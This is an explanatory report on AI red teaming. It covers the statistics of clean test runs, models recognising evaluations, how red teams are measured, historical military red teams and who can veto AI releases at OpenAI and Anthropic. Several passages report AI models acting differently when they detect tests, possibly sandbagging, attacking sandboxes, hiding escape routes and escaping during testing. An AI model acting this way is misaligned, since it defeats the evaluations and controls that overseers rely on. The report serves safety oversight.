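Suppose a red team sends a model 300 harmful requests and the model refuses them all. If the model fails at a rate p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of n refusals in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p this gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. The 300 refusals therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%.

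A rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 harmful answers to a million harmful requests. The true rate may be much lower, but the test cannot show that. The team would need about 3 million attempts without a harmful answer to bring the limit down to one in a million.

Even very large automated test runs can miss the rarest failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) points out that a run of a million conversations is unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in ten million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%. A run of that size with no failures would only show that the rate is below about 3 in a million, 30 times the true rate.

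The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and a red team's attempts seldom are. If the 300 requests are ten ideas, each reworded 30 times, and all the rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the team has made only ten independent attempts. If none of the ten succeeds, the result is still compatible with a failure rate of about 26%. Feffer and colleagues describe a similar problem in an early exercise, in which testers with limited time kept returning to one kind of harm because the model produced it easily.

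Attackers create a bigger problem because they choose their requests rather than drawing them at random from the red team's list. An attacker with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, even without learning from failure. Real attackers adjust their methods after failures and reuse the ones that work, so their success rate rises. They can also publish a jailbreak for others to use. In Anthropic's challenge, the success rate per chat would have made the safeguards look nearly perfect, even though one team had found a jailbreak that worked at every level.

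For this reason, the effort needed to break a safeguard is often more informative than the share of attempts it blocks. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work suggesting that a long enough prompt will elicit any output a model has some chance of producing. They conclude that developers should aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. The 3/n rule is more useful for failures that people encounter by accident in ordinary use, provided the test conversations resemble real ones.

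### Models that recognise tests

Even a very large test is misleading if the model detects it and behaves differently as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. They asked 12 models up to five yes-or-no questions about each transcript and combined the answers into a score.

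The main measure is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen evaluation a higher score than a randomly chosen real transcript. Guessing would give 50%. The 12 models reached between 76% and 89%, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The exact figures depend on the method, because questions that worked well for one model could work poorly for another, and the results changed with the model that had written the real transcripts.

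Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results show whether a model can recognise a test, but not whether it considers this unprompted or acts on it. Other evidence suggests that some models do both. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation, and it may have recognised the test in others without mentioning it. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers changed a model's safety-related behaviour by altering the internal signals linked to test recognition.

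A safety measure can look more effective than it is if models recognise that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* gives the example of training meant to reduce scheming, which made covert misbehaviour rarer in tests but also made models more aware of their situation. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

A test can still be valid if the model recognises it. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment. If an unusual request makes a model suspicious in a test, it would probably do so in real use too, so the test could still predict the model's behaviour. This reasoning does not apply to suspicion caused by a fake computer network, because the model would not encounter that network after deployment.

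OpenAI has tried to remove the artificial cues that make tests recognisable by replaying real conversations. It takes a recent conversation with an older model, deletes that model's last reply, has the new model write another, and checks the new reply for misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of traditional evaluations. The replays also predicted the rate of misbehaviour after release fairly well. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though some were off by much more.

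Replays also have limits. Li and colleagues found that replacing recent messages in a conversation left traces of the model that had written the earlier ones. This is probably a smaller problem for OpenAI, which replays conversations with earlier models of the same family. A more serious limit is that the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Ordinary users seldom give a model a good opportunity to sabotage its developer, so red teams still have to invent such situations, which give a model the strongest evidence that it is being tested.

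### Measuring the red team

When a red team finds no flaw in a model, the result is stronger evidence if the team would probably have found a flaw if there were one. Developers can measure how well the team finds flaws by comparing it with other attackers, or by giving it a flawed model and seeing whether it finds the flaw.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) set the goal that the company's internal red team should be better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. These programmes pay outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and announced in October 2026 that it had met the goal.

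Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares an automated red-teaming system the company built with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The system attempted the same eight questions on three generations of classifiers, which gave 24 comparisons. It beat the best human submission in 23 and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months.

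This is strong evidence that AI systems can now outdo skilled people at attacking a known kind of safeguard with a known goal. It is less clear how far the result extends, because the comparisons reused the same eight questions, all about biological weapons, and so are not 24 independent tests. Anthropic also judged the outcome itself. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* accepts people by application and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and attackers who would never apply might have other skills. Anthropic has now removed the goal from its roadmap, although a red team that is ahead of outsiders this year could fall behind them later.

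People also chose the eight questions. Bullwinkel and colleagues argued in 2025 that automation lets a team try more attacks, but people should still decide which risks matter and define new kinds of harm. Anthropic's result has weakened the case for using people to carry out attacks, but not for having them look for risks that nobody has listed. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed the frameworks of 12 companies and found that most scored near zero on commitments to identify unknown risks, for example through open-ended red teaming.

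When a developer uses its own models to test containment or alignment, the models could also fail on purpose. OpenAI's strongest models attack its sandboxes, and one with a reason to keep an escape route secret could hide it. A clean result is therefore reliable only if the models tried as hard as they could. There is no evidence that any model has deliberately failed at OpenAI, but the result would be easier to trust if people or another company's models also attacked the sandboxes.

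The second way to measure a red team is to give it a flaw to find. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, teams searched for a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a model. The organisers know what was planted, so they can tell whether a team that reports nothing has missed something. With an ordinary model, an empty report could mean either that the model is good or that the team searched poorly, and nobody can tell which.

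Anthropic has also attacked its own arguments about alignment using "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. It published the findings in its risk reports but admits that it did less of this work than it had planned. It also stopped routinely checking whether samples of its training data matched the principles it sets for Claude, because the checks had found nothing that other reviews missed. Stopping may have been sensible, but planting a few bad examples in the data would have shown whether the checks were redundant or just not sensitive enough to catch problems.

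### The security theatre debate

The term "red team" came to AI from military war games and then cybersecurity. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever held. Governments also took up the idea, and a US executive order mentioned red teaming eight times.

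Feffer and colleagues argued in January 2024 that enthusiasm for red teaming had gone too far. They examined six exercises, including those for GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, along with 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what a red team should test, who should belong to it or what it should report. Some expert teams worked for six or seven months before a release, while crowdworkers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and none disclosed its full cost.

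Every exercise found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues suggested that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicts of interest, while outside teams that might recommend it lack the power to enforce their recommendation. They concluded that presenting red teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them.

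Their criticism was narrower than the phrase suggests. They accepted that companies might do effective work in private, and they found that in every case red teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Six exercises chosen from public reports cannot show how often internal findings stop a model, since a company has little reason to announce a model it never released. None of the six had stopped a release, but OpenAI has since held back GPT-6.1 Astra after concerns arose in internal testing.

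Microsoft's team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, answered some of the doubts by describing its methods. It starts with a possible harm and works backwards to the ways someone might cause it. It also attacks the whole product, because the weak point is often outside the model. In one case the team found an outdated component in a video-processing service that could have given an attacker access to internal systems. Testing the model's answers would have missed this conventional security flaw. The service's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

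Bullwinkel and colleagues also disagree that a red team should certify a product as safe. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models, and they expect the work never to be complete. Their position reasonably answers the charge that red teaming promises too much. It also means that a manager who reports that a model "passed red teaming" has misunderstood what the team did.

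*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* nevertheless repeated part of the criticism in 2025, arguing that AI red teams still focused too narrowly on technical flaws in models. It treated red teaming as one small part of the tools that AI safety needs. The objection only partly applies to Microsoft's work on whole products and OpenAI's attacks on its research systems. Disclosure has improved less. When Anthropic announced that its automated system had beaten the bounty hunters, it gave the totals but did not describe the individual comparisons, and promised to publish more later.

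Feffer and colleagues proposed that developers answer a set of questions about each exercise, covering the version tested, the team's skills and resources, the threshold of acceptable risk, and who must fix what the team finds. They also wanted reports to list important risks that the team knew it had not examined. A decision-maker could use this information to judge how thorough the exercise was.

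Better reports would not resolve the complaint that red teams lack power. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams are responsible for fixing them. None of the red team's eight lessons covers who may stop a launch if a product team does not fix a risk.

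## Red teams in defence and intelligence

Armed forces and intelligence agencies appointed people to disagree with them long before AI companies existed. Some of these critics persuaded officials to change plans, while others wrote papers that had little effect or reached the conclusion their sponsors already favoured. Declassified records of two American cases are detailed enough to compare how officials chose the critics, what rules they set and what they did with the results.

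### Team B

In the 1970s the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and other American agencies produced a yearly National Intelligence Estimate, an official forecast of Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought with some reason that these forecasts were too complacent. The 1964 estimate had predicted that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970. The actual number was 1,371, according to Raymond Garthoff in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

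The board proposed in 1975 that outside experts examine the same data as the agencies. William Colby, the CIA's director, resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. Two of the three outside panels dealt with technical questions, Soviet air defences and missile accuracy. The third dealt with Soviet strategic objectives and is the one people usually mean by "Team B".

Richard Pipes, a historian at Harvard, led Team B. Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, recalled asking CIA officials whether the panel should judge between competing views or argue for an alternative. They answered that if it disagreed with the official estimate, it should make the strongest case it could. Pipes took two members from the CIA's list of candidates and proposed nine more, of whom the agency accepted seven. The members argued heatedly over their general assessment and at one point expected to write separate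 majority and minority statements. They eventually edited the text until everyone could accept it, so readers saw no sign of these disagreements.

Team B concluded that within ten years the Soviet Union might expect to be strong enough to challenge the West directly. It estimated that the Soviets would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and predicted a mobile anti-missile system that never appeared. It had no evidence that the Soviets were developing a way to find submarines without using sound, and it treated the lack of evidence as ominous. It also described an accelerating military build-up when Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of spending. Garthoff concluded that virtually all of its criticisms of the official estimate had proved wrong.

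In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence criticised the exercise's procedure but did not try to decide who was right about the Soviet Union. It concluded that the choice of Team B's members had "predetermined" the outcome. The CIA had also weakened the exercise by sending relatively junior analysts to debate prominent opponents, and someone had leaked a one-sided version to the press. The two technical panels worked much better, and the committee credited them with real give-and-take. They had the same sponsors and deadline as Team B, but their questions were narrower and easier to settle with evidence, and their members needed technical knowledge more than a political outlook.

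Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that if the aim was to find out why earlier estimates had misled people, it made sense to choose experts who doubted them. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge the quality of two forecasts without asking which is more accurate. His objection was reasonable, but later evidence has counted heavily against Team B.

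Moynihan's defence is stronger. A panel of sceptics can be useful if readers treat its report as the case for one side, but it will mislead readers who take it for an independent second opinion. The panel could also be right about the CIA's methods even if it was wrong about Soviet forces. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still defends the panel's complaint that analysts looked at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation.

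Team B had little direct effect on later estimates. The CIA history attributes the few changes that matched Team B's technical criticisms to new evidence, although the exercise encouraged military intelligence agencies that already held similar views. Team B's conclusions gained more acceptance outside the agencies. Moynihan observed in 1978 that they had gone from "heresy to respectability" in Washington in about a year.

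### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command held a large war game, Millennium Challenge, to test a new way of fighting called "rapid decisive operations". The game combined computer simulations with live exercises. The American side was Blue and the enemy was Red. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) reported that the game was set in Iran and had been in preparation for at least two years.

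Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, commanded Red. Early in the game he attacked a fleet of 16 American ships before they could strike, according to OODA Loop, a security news site. A retired naval officer who assessed the damage counted several major warships and four amphibious ships among the losses. The controllers ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them major warships or amphibious ships, and continued the game.

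Van Riper wrote in a report that August, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (National Security Archive, 2002), that the controllers had "re-engineered" the losses to leave Blue the minimum number of ships it needed to continue. From 29 July the exercise director also bypassed Van Riper and instructed Red's chief of staff directly. Another message to Red's units specified which of their air-defence radars were switched on. As a result, Blue no longer faced an enemy commander who could adapt to its actions.

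Other rules had limited Red from the start:

- it could not begin a major attack between nine at night and nine in the morning;
- it could fire ballistic missiles only during set periods and had to give notice;
- it could not hinder Blue's forces as they arrived in the region.

Blue had weapons that did not yet exist. It fired 67 more missile-defence interceptors than the Navy would have owned at the time of the scenario, even if the first deliveries had come a year early. Van Riper warned against drawing any conclusion from the success of Blue's missile defence.

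Many of the restrictions had practical causes. The controllers lacked the staff for a full night shift, some of the simulations ran on computers tied to real military systems, and the live events had to run on schedule. The report rates several of the restrictions as minor, and Van Riper had an obvious interest in how people remembered the game.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, sided with Van Riper. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), its task force judged that Millennium Challenge had been more of a demonstration than an experiment, because the organisers had arranged events in a way that ruled out free play. The task force cited Van Riper's concerns, so its judgement is not fully independent of them.

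The controllers could reasonably put the ships back, since ending a game of this size after a few days would have wasted the rest of it. But the opening defeat was still a result, and anything Blue achieved later depended on the controllers' help. The analysis plan had left little room for such a result, because it defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, with no mention of abandoning it. Joint Forces Command staff later told the task force that they needed to bring in red teams earlier, before large sums of money, and therefore careers, depended on a concept.

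### Permanent devil's advocates

Team B and Van Riper's force were temporary. Israel set up a permanent office after Egypt and Syria surprised it in October 1973. A commission of inquiry found that the country's leaders had received only one assessment, from military intelligence. According to an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, one outcome was a Review Department inside military intelligence, created to act as devil's advocate and prevent another failure to warn. People call it *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase that roughly means "the opposite is likely".

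Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, described an office with experienced officers whom other analysts respected. These officers criticised the research division's assessments, wrote papers arguing against them, and sent memos directly to the head of military intelligence and senior decision-makers. This praise comes from a former head of that division, who knew how analysts reacted to the office but also had a reason to present the reforms as a success.

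The office did not prevent Hamas's attack from Gaza in October 2023 from surprising Israel. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War*, calls this an apparent failure of Israeli intelligence. The outcome alone does not show whether the devil's advocates missed the danger or others ignored them. Roll, in *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?*, blames institutional resistance and a lack of political resolve for the limited reforms that followed Israel's repeated reviews of its intelligence system.

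Another problem with a permanent devil's advocate is that, if it argues against every assessment, it is just as likely to object when the assessment is right as when it is wrong. The objection alone then counts for nothing under Bloomfield and Rushby's measure of evidence, so readers must judge the reasons behind it. Busy readers may not do that for a critic who always disagrees. Red Teams' *The Devil's Advocate in Intelligence*, which reproduces a summary of research by Eyal Pascovich, notes that the contrary view is sometimes artificial.

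American agencies considered a devil's advocate programme after the same war but never carried it out. Marchio nevertheless found that its lessons later informed the CIA's Red Cell. CIA director George Tenet decided to create this unit the day after the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to the blog Isegoria, Tenet told the unit's founders, "Tell me things others don't", and asked them to make senior officials uncomfortable.

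The Red Cell is small and semi-independent. Most of its staff have come from the CIA's main analytic branch, and some analysts from other agencies serve there temporarily. Clement writes in *The Early Years of Intel Integration* that it began with terrorism and later covered most subjects. It challenges assumptions and imagines unlikely events. Its disagreement with an official assessment can be informative because it does not have to oppose every one, as a devil's advocate might.

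There is little public evidence of how often the Red Cell has changed a decision. It already existed in October 2002, when American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The unit was then concerned mainly with terrorism, so this error is not a fair test of it, but it shows that an agency can have official contrarians and still make a serious mistake on a subject outside their remit.

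### Experiments on assigned and sincere dissent

Psychologists and management researchers have tested whether appointing a critic improves decisions. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes a typical experiment. Participants read about a company and recommended a strategy for it. Some received an expert's plan, and others also received a devil's advocate's critique, in writing or on videotape. Another group used "dialectical inquiry", which sets the plan against a counter-plan based on opposite assumptions.

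Early experiments gave conflicting results, so Charles Schwenk combined them in a 1990 meta-analysis. He found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's plan alone, but that dialectical inquiry had no clear overall advantage over either. Valacich and Schwenk later summarised the research more favourably in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, writing that both methods improved on conflict-free expert advice.

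The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether a critic who has been told to disagree works as well as one who means it. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and saw that two other people also favoured a low sum. In some groups, another person argued for a high sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers had written the same arguments for both, so any difference in the participants' thinking had to come from what they believed about the speaker. The devil's advocate mainly prompted participants to think of more support for their original view.

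Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose personal opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. The result for the third kind is the most surprising, because this advocate believed the argument. Being asked to play the part seems to have been enough to weaken the effect. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explained that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending.

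Varol (2018) overstates this research in concluding that devil's advocates do not work. Schwenk's meta-analysis found that a critique helped compared with no critique, while Nemeth and colleagues found that sincere dissent helped more than assigned dissent. Both findings can be true, especially since a written critique may contain facts that improve a decision whatever readers think of its author.

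Sincere dissent can improve a group's decision even when the dissenter is wrong. Psychologists later gave 135 three-person groups a hiring decision in which each member held different information about the candidates. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups whose members disagreed did significantly better, even if nobody had started with the right answer, mainly because they discussed the information more intensively.

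These experiments were short and did not affect anyone's career. In a company, a sincere dissenter may annoy the person who decides on promotions, so employees will probably dissent less often than the experiments suggest. Managers cannot order people to be sincere, but they can look for employees who already have doubts about a launch and give them time and protection to investigate.

The experiments also concern arguments, whereas many red teams carry out attacks. If an attack gets past a misuse filter, the filter has failed, whether or not the attacker believed it was weak. Sincerity probably matters more for safety case reviewers, who have to persuade colleagues that a line of reasoning is wrong. But a successful attack can also fail to persuade if those in charge control the scoring, as Van Riper found.

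### Conditions for a useful red team

William Schneider, chairman of the Defense Science Board, called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best" in a memo forwarding a report by the board's task force on red teams. The task force had looked at red teams inside and outside the US military and found that a red team could fail by losing its independence or by guessing what its sponsor wanted to hear. It could also be so far from the decision, or from the people it was testing, that everyone treated it as "just another sideline critic". It could lose decision-makers' trust if it leaked. Task force members who had served on red teams said they had rarely received a clear objective.

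The task force's main example of success was a Navy programme, begun in the early 1970s, to find ways an enemy might locate and threaten American missile submarines. The team had stable funding, skilled staff and access to details of the submarines. It answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management who could order changes. Its work also helped the Navy's own submarine hunters, so they had a reason to want its findings.

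A missile-defence project produced good results but had less influence. Every few months or years, about half a dozen young engineers with no classified information used commercial software and ordinary machine tools to try to build devices that could defeat American defences. Several of the devices worked in flight tests, but the task force could not tell whether the project had much effect on the programme. The engineers showed that a fairly unsophisticated enemy could build such countermeasures, but it was not clear that anyone had to respond.

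The task force concluded from such cases that a red team needs "top cover", meaning support from someone senior enough to protect it and make others consider its findings. It also needs independence, but must keep its work confidential and deliver it in time to be useful. It should work closely with the people it tests, and managers should involve it before they have spent most of the money, though not so early that it kills promising ideas. The task force considered culture perhaps the most important condition, and noted that the organisations most in need of red teams often have a culture hostile to them.

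The British Ministry of Defence also emphasises independence. It defines red teaming as the independent use of structured, creative and critical thinking to help an "end user" make a better-informed decision, according to WiredGov's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026). A red team therefore needs a particular person to advise. The Office of Net Assessment and Challenge gives independent advice directly to the Defence Secretary, according to Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023).

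The Defense Science Board's conditions are sensible, but they come from experience and judgment, not from a comparison of many red teams. The task force also had ties to the practice it was assessing. Jasper Welch, one of its members, had served on Team B, and John Foster had been on the advisory board that asked for it. The conditions and the cases deal more with whether people listen to a red team than with whether it is right. Team B had strong backing from senior officials, access to secret data and freedom to criticise, but it still overstated the threat because nobody with a different outlook had enough influence over its conclusions.

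The advice was also hard to put into practice. In 2008, another Defense Science Board study again urged the Pentagon to use red teams at every level, according to *New Threats Must Drive Big DoD Changes* (2009).

### What an AI company could copy

An AI company could adopt many of these practices without a military structure. It could give a red team a written objective, full details of the safeguards and time to work well before launch. It could also copy the missile-defence project by having one team attack with inside knowledge and another with only public information. If both teams succeed, the weakness is serious because an attacker would not need inside knowledge. If only the first team succeeds, the company's protection depends partly on secrecy.

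The experience of Millennium Challenge suggests that developers should write down, before testing begins, which results would count against a launch. If a red team breaks a safeguard, the developer may repair it and continue testing, just as the controllers could put ships back in the game. But the report to the decision-maker should still include the first failure and every restriction on the attackers. Van Riper's list, which rates how much each restriction affected the test, would be a good model.

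To avoid another Team B, the company should not let one executive choose all the reviewers, whether that executive wants to launch or to delay. It could choose some reviewers for their doubts and others for their confidence, and publish or at least record their disagreements. Reviewers should also state what evidence would change their minds. This is particularly important for models that may hide their abilities, because a reviewer could treat a bad test result as proof of danger and a good one as proof of concealment, which is how Team B reasoned about Soviet submarine detection.

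Top cover, meaning protection from a senior official, is harder for an AI company to copy. The Navy's red team could report to an official outside the submarine programme who still had authority over that programme, because the Navy is much larger than any one programme. At an AI company whose main business is a few frontier models, almost every executive has a stake in the next release. The chief executive can protect a red team from product managers but also decides on the launch. A board committee is further from the product but may know less about it. Whether anyone can block a release depends on the company's own rules.

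Military red teams also benefit from sharing a purpose with the people they test. Everyone in the Navy wanted its submarines to stay hidden from the Soviet Union, and a weakness in them would have been just as dangerous if rival navies' submarines had it too. By contrast, a company that delays a model bears the losses itself, while much of the benefit goes to people outside it.

A chain of command can also silence a red team. The exercise director had the authority to take control of Van Riper's force, and did so. Military officers often return to work for the people they criticised, and the task force observed that engineers will hesitate to challenge a chief engineer they will later work for again. AI companies have this problem too, but they can at least guarantee a reviewer's pay and next position before the review begins.

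## Who has the power to stop a release

At most AI developers, an executive makes the final deployment decision. Published rules also name reviewers who advise that executive, and sometimes a board that can overrule the decision. The rules differ most in what happens when a reviewer objects and the executive still wants to go ahead.

### OpenAI's releases

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews every frontier model the company plans to release. It also reviews major changes to existing models, such as publishing their weights, and AI agents for internal use if they are a substantial advance in capability. If the group wants more evidence or better safeguards, it must try to keep its requests as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible.

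The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and go ahead. OpenAI's leaders can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The group therefore cannot hold up a release by withholding its recommendation, unlike Britain's offshore regulator, which could cause delay by withholding its acceptance of a safety case.

The same leaders appoint the group's members and its chair, who makes any final decisions. Members serve one-year terms, which the leaders may renew. In April 2025 the chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Short terms bring in new people before reviewers grow too close to the teams they review, but members who want another term depend on the executives whose releases they have judged.

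The group has more authority over findings than over releases. It approves OpenAI's descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm, and it determines whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it finds that a model has reached the Critical level, the framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the framework reserves "all final decisions" for the leadership, so it is unclear whether the chief executive could set aside such a finding as well.

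To make these findings, the group needs staff who can test models and write reports. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a dispute over whether OpenAI still has a dedicated team for this. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team remained.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. On 1 September, it used the existing thresholds to rate Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. The April 2025 version therefore remains the best public guide to who decides.

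OpenAI's more recent wording is looser. In November 2026 the company wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. The statement covered research and internal deployment as well as release, so it does not show that OpenAI has dropped the group's review of releases, but it leaves unclear which decisions the group must review.

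### OpenAI's board committee

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has the clearest power to stop a release against the chief executive's wishes. Its current powers date from October 2025, when OpenAI finished restructuring as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by a nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring in return for a list of commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report by lawyers and policy advocates from two AI safety organisations, examined how well OpenAI had kept those commitments.

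OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit's board, can require safeguards, including halting a release. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no resistance.

The agreements also gave the committee a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions it covers, so outsiders do not know whether a release has to wait for the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee steps in. Unless its approval is required, the committee may not see every release and would have to learn that something was wrong before it could intervene.

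The framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and demand reports, while the board has the power to reverse a decision. But the framework doesn't explicitly require executives to tell the committee when they reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so the committee may not always find out. Employees may ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, so they could discover that executives had overridden it, but only if they asked.

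Not For Private Gain also questioned the committee's independence and resources. In September 2026 every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had their own staff. Directors who serve on both boards probably know the company's plans better than outsiders would, but they must disregard shareholders' interests in some decisions and weigh them in others.

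For releases in the European Union, the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, also oversees the most serious risks, according to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

Some dangerous decisions come long before anyone proposes a release. Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed senior executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said nobody added any protections. The New York Times saw the messages, and its account appeared in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them.

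Employees quoted in the same account said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. If that is right, Altman, who approves releases, had little part in the decisions that let the models escape. A veto over release would also have come too late, because the attack happened while the models were still being tested.

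### Vetoes over OpenAI's training runs

OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on 28 September 2026, give each senior leader who reviews a run's safety case a veto over the run. According to IT之家, the reviewers are a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The head of safety could therefore stop a run without persuading the others.

OpenAI also recommends holding the research leaders in charge of a run responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and including this in their performance reviews. Leaders judged only on a model's progress have little reason to look for problems that would slow it down. But if leaders lose credit for every incident they report, they may report fewer, so it would be safer to reward them for finding problems early and responding well.

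Under one of the guidelines, a run should pause automatically, without anyone using a veto, if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert about it within a set time. By contrast, OpenAI's leaders may go ahead with a release even if the Safety Advisory Group has made no recommendation.

The guidelines do not cover deployment, so the head of safety could block a model's training but has no comparable published veto over its release. The guidelines may omit deployment because the incidents that led to them happened while OpenAI was training and testing models.

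OpenAI has begun to apply the guidelines but expects to change them, and it is still working on a framework to turn its practices into rules. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration, so a senior leader may have a veto over a document that falls short of one and would have to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

The commentator thezvi welcomed the vetoes but wanted the board and technical staff to have them too, so that they would not all be held at one level of management. This criticism is reasonable, because two of the three leaders run research and all three work under the same chief executive. An engineer who has watched a model misbehave may also know something that none of them does. But every additional veto gives someone else the chance to block a safe model by mistake.

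### Anthropic's two approvers

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide what the company may develop or deploy. Anthropic's experts first assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The two approvers receive the draft with this feedback and also decide whether the assessment is adequate.

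Anthropic's two approvers must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. If the Stress-Testing team objected and the approvers went ahead, the directors and trustees would receive the objection without having to ask for it. OpenAI's framework does not guarantee that its board committee would receive such an objection. But Anthropic's board and trustees would receive the objection only after the decision, which they do not normally have to approve. The board would have to use its general authority over the company to intervene.

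Because the policy requires both the chief executive and the officer to approve a report, either could presumably block it. The policy does not explain how they would settle a disagreement. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves deployment decisions and receives reports of violations. A determined officer therefore has enough authority to stop a release, but one who is too keen to launch could weaken several of the checks at once.

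#### When the review comes after the decision

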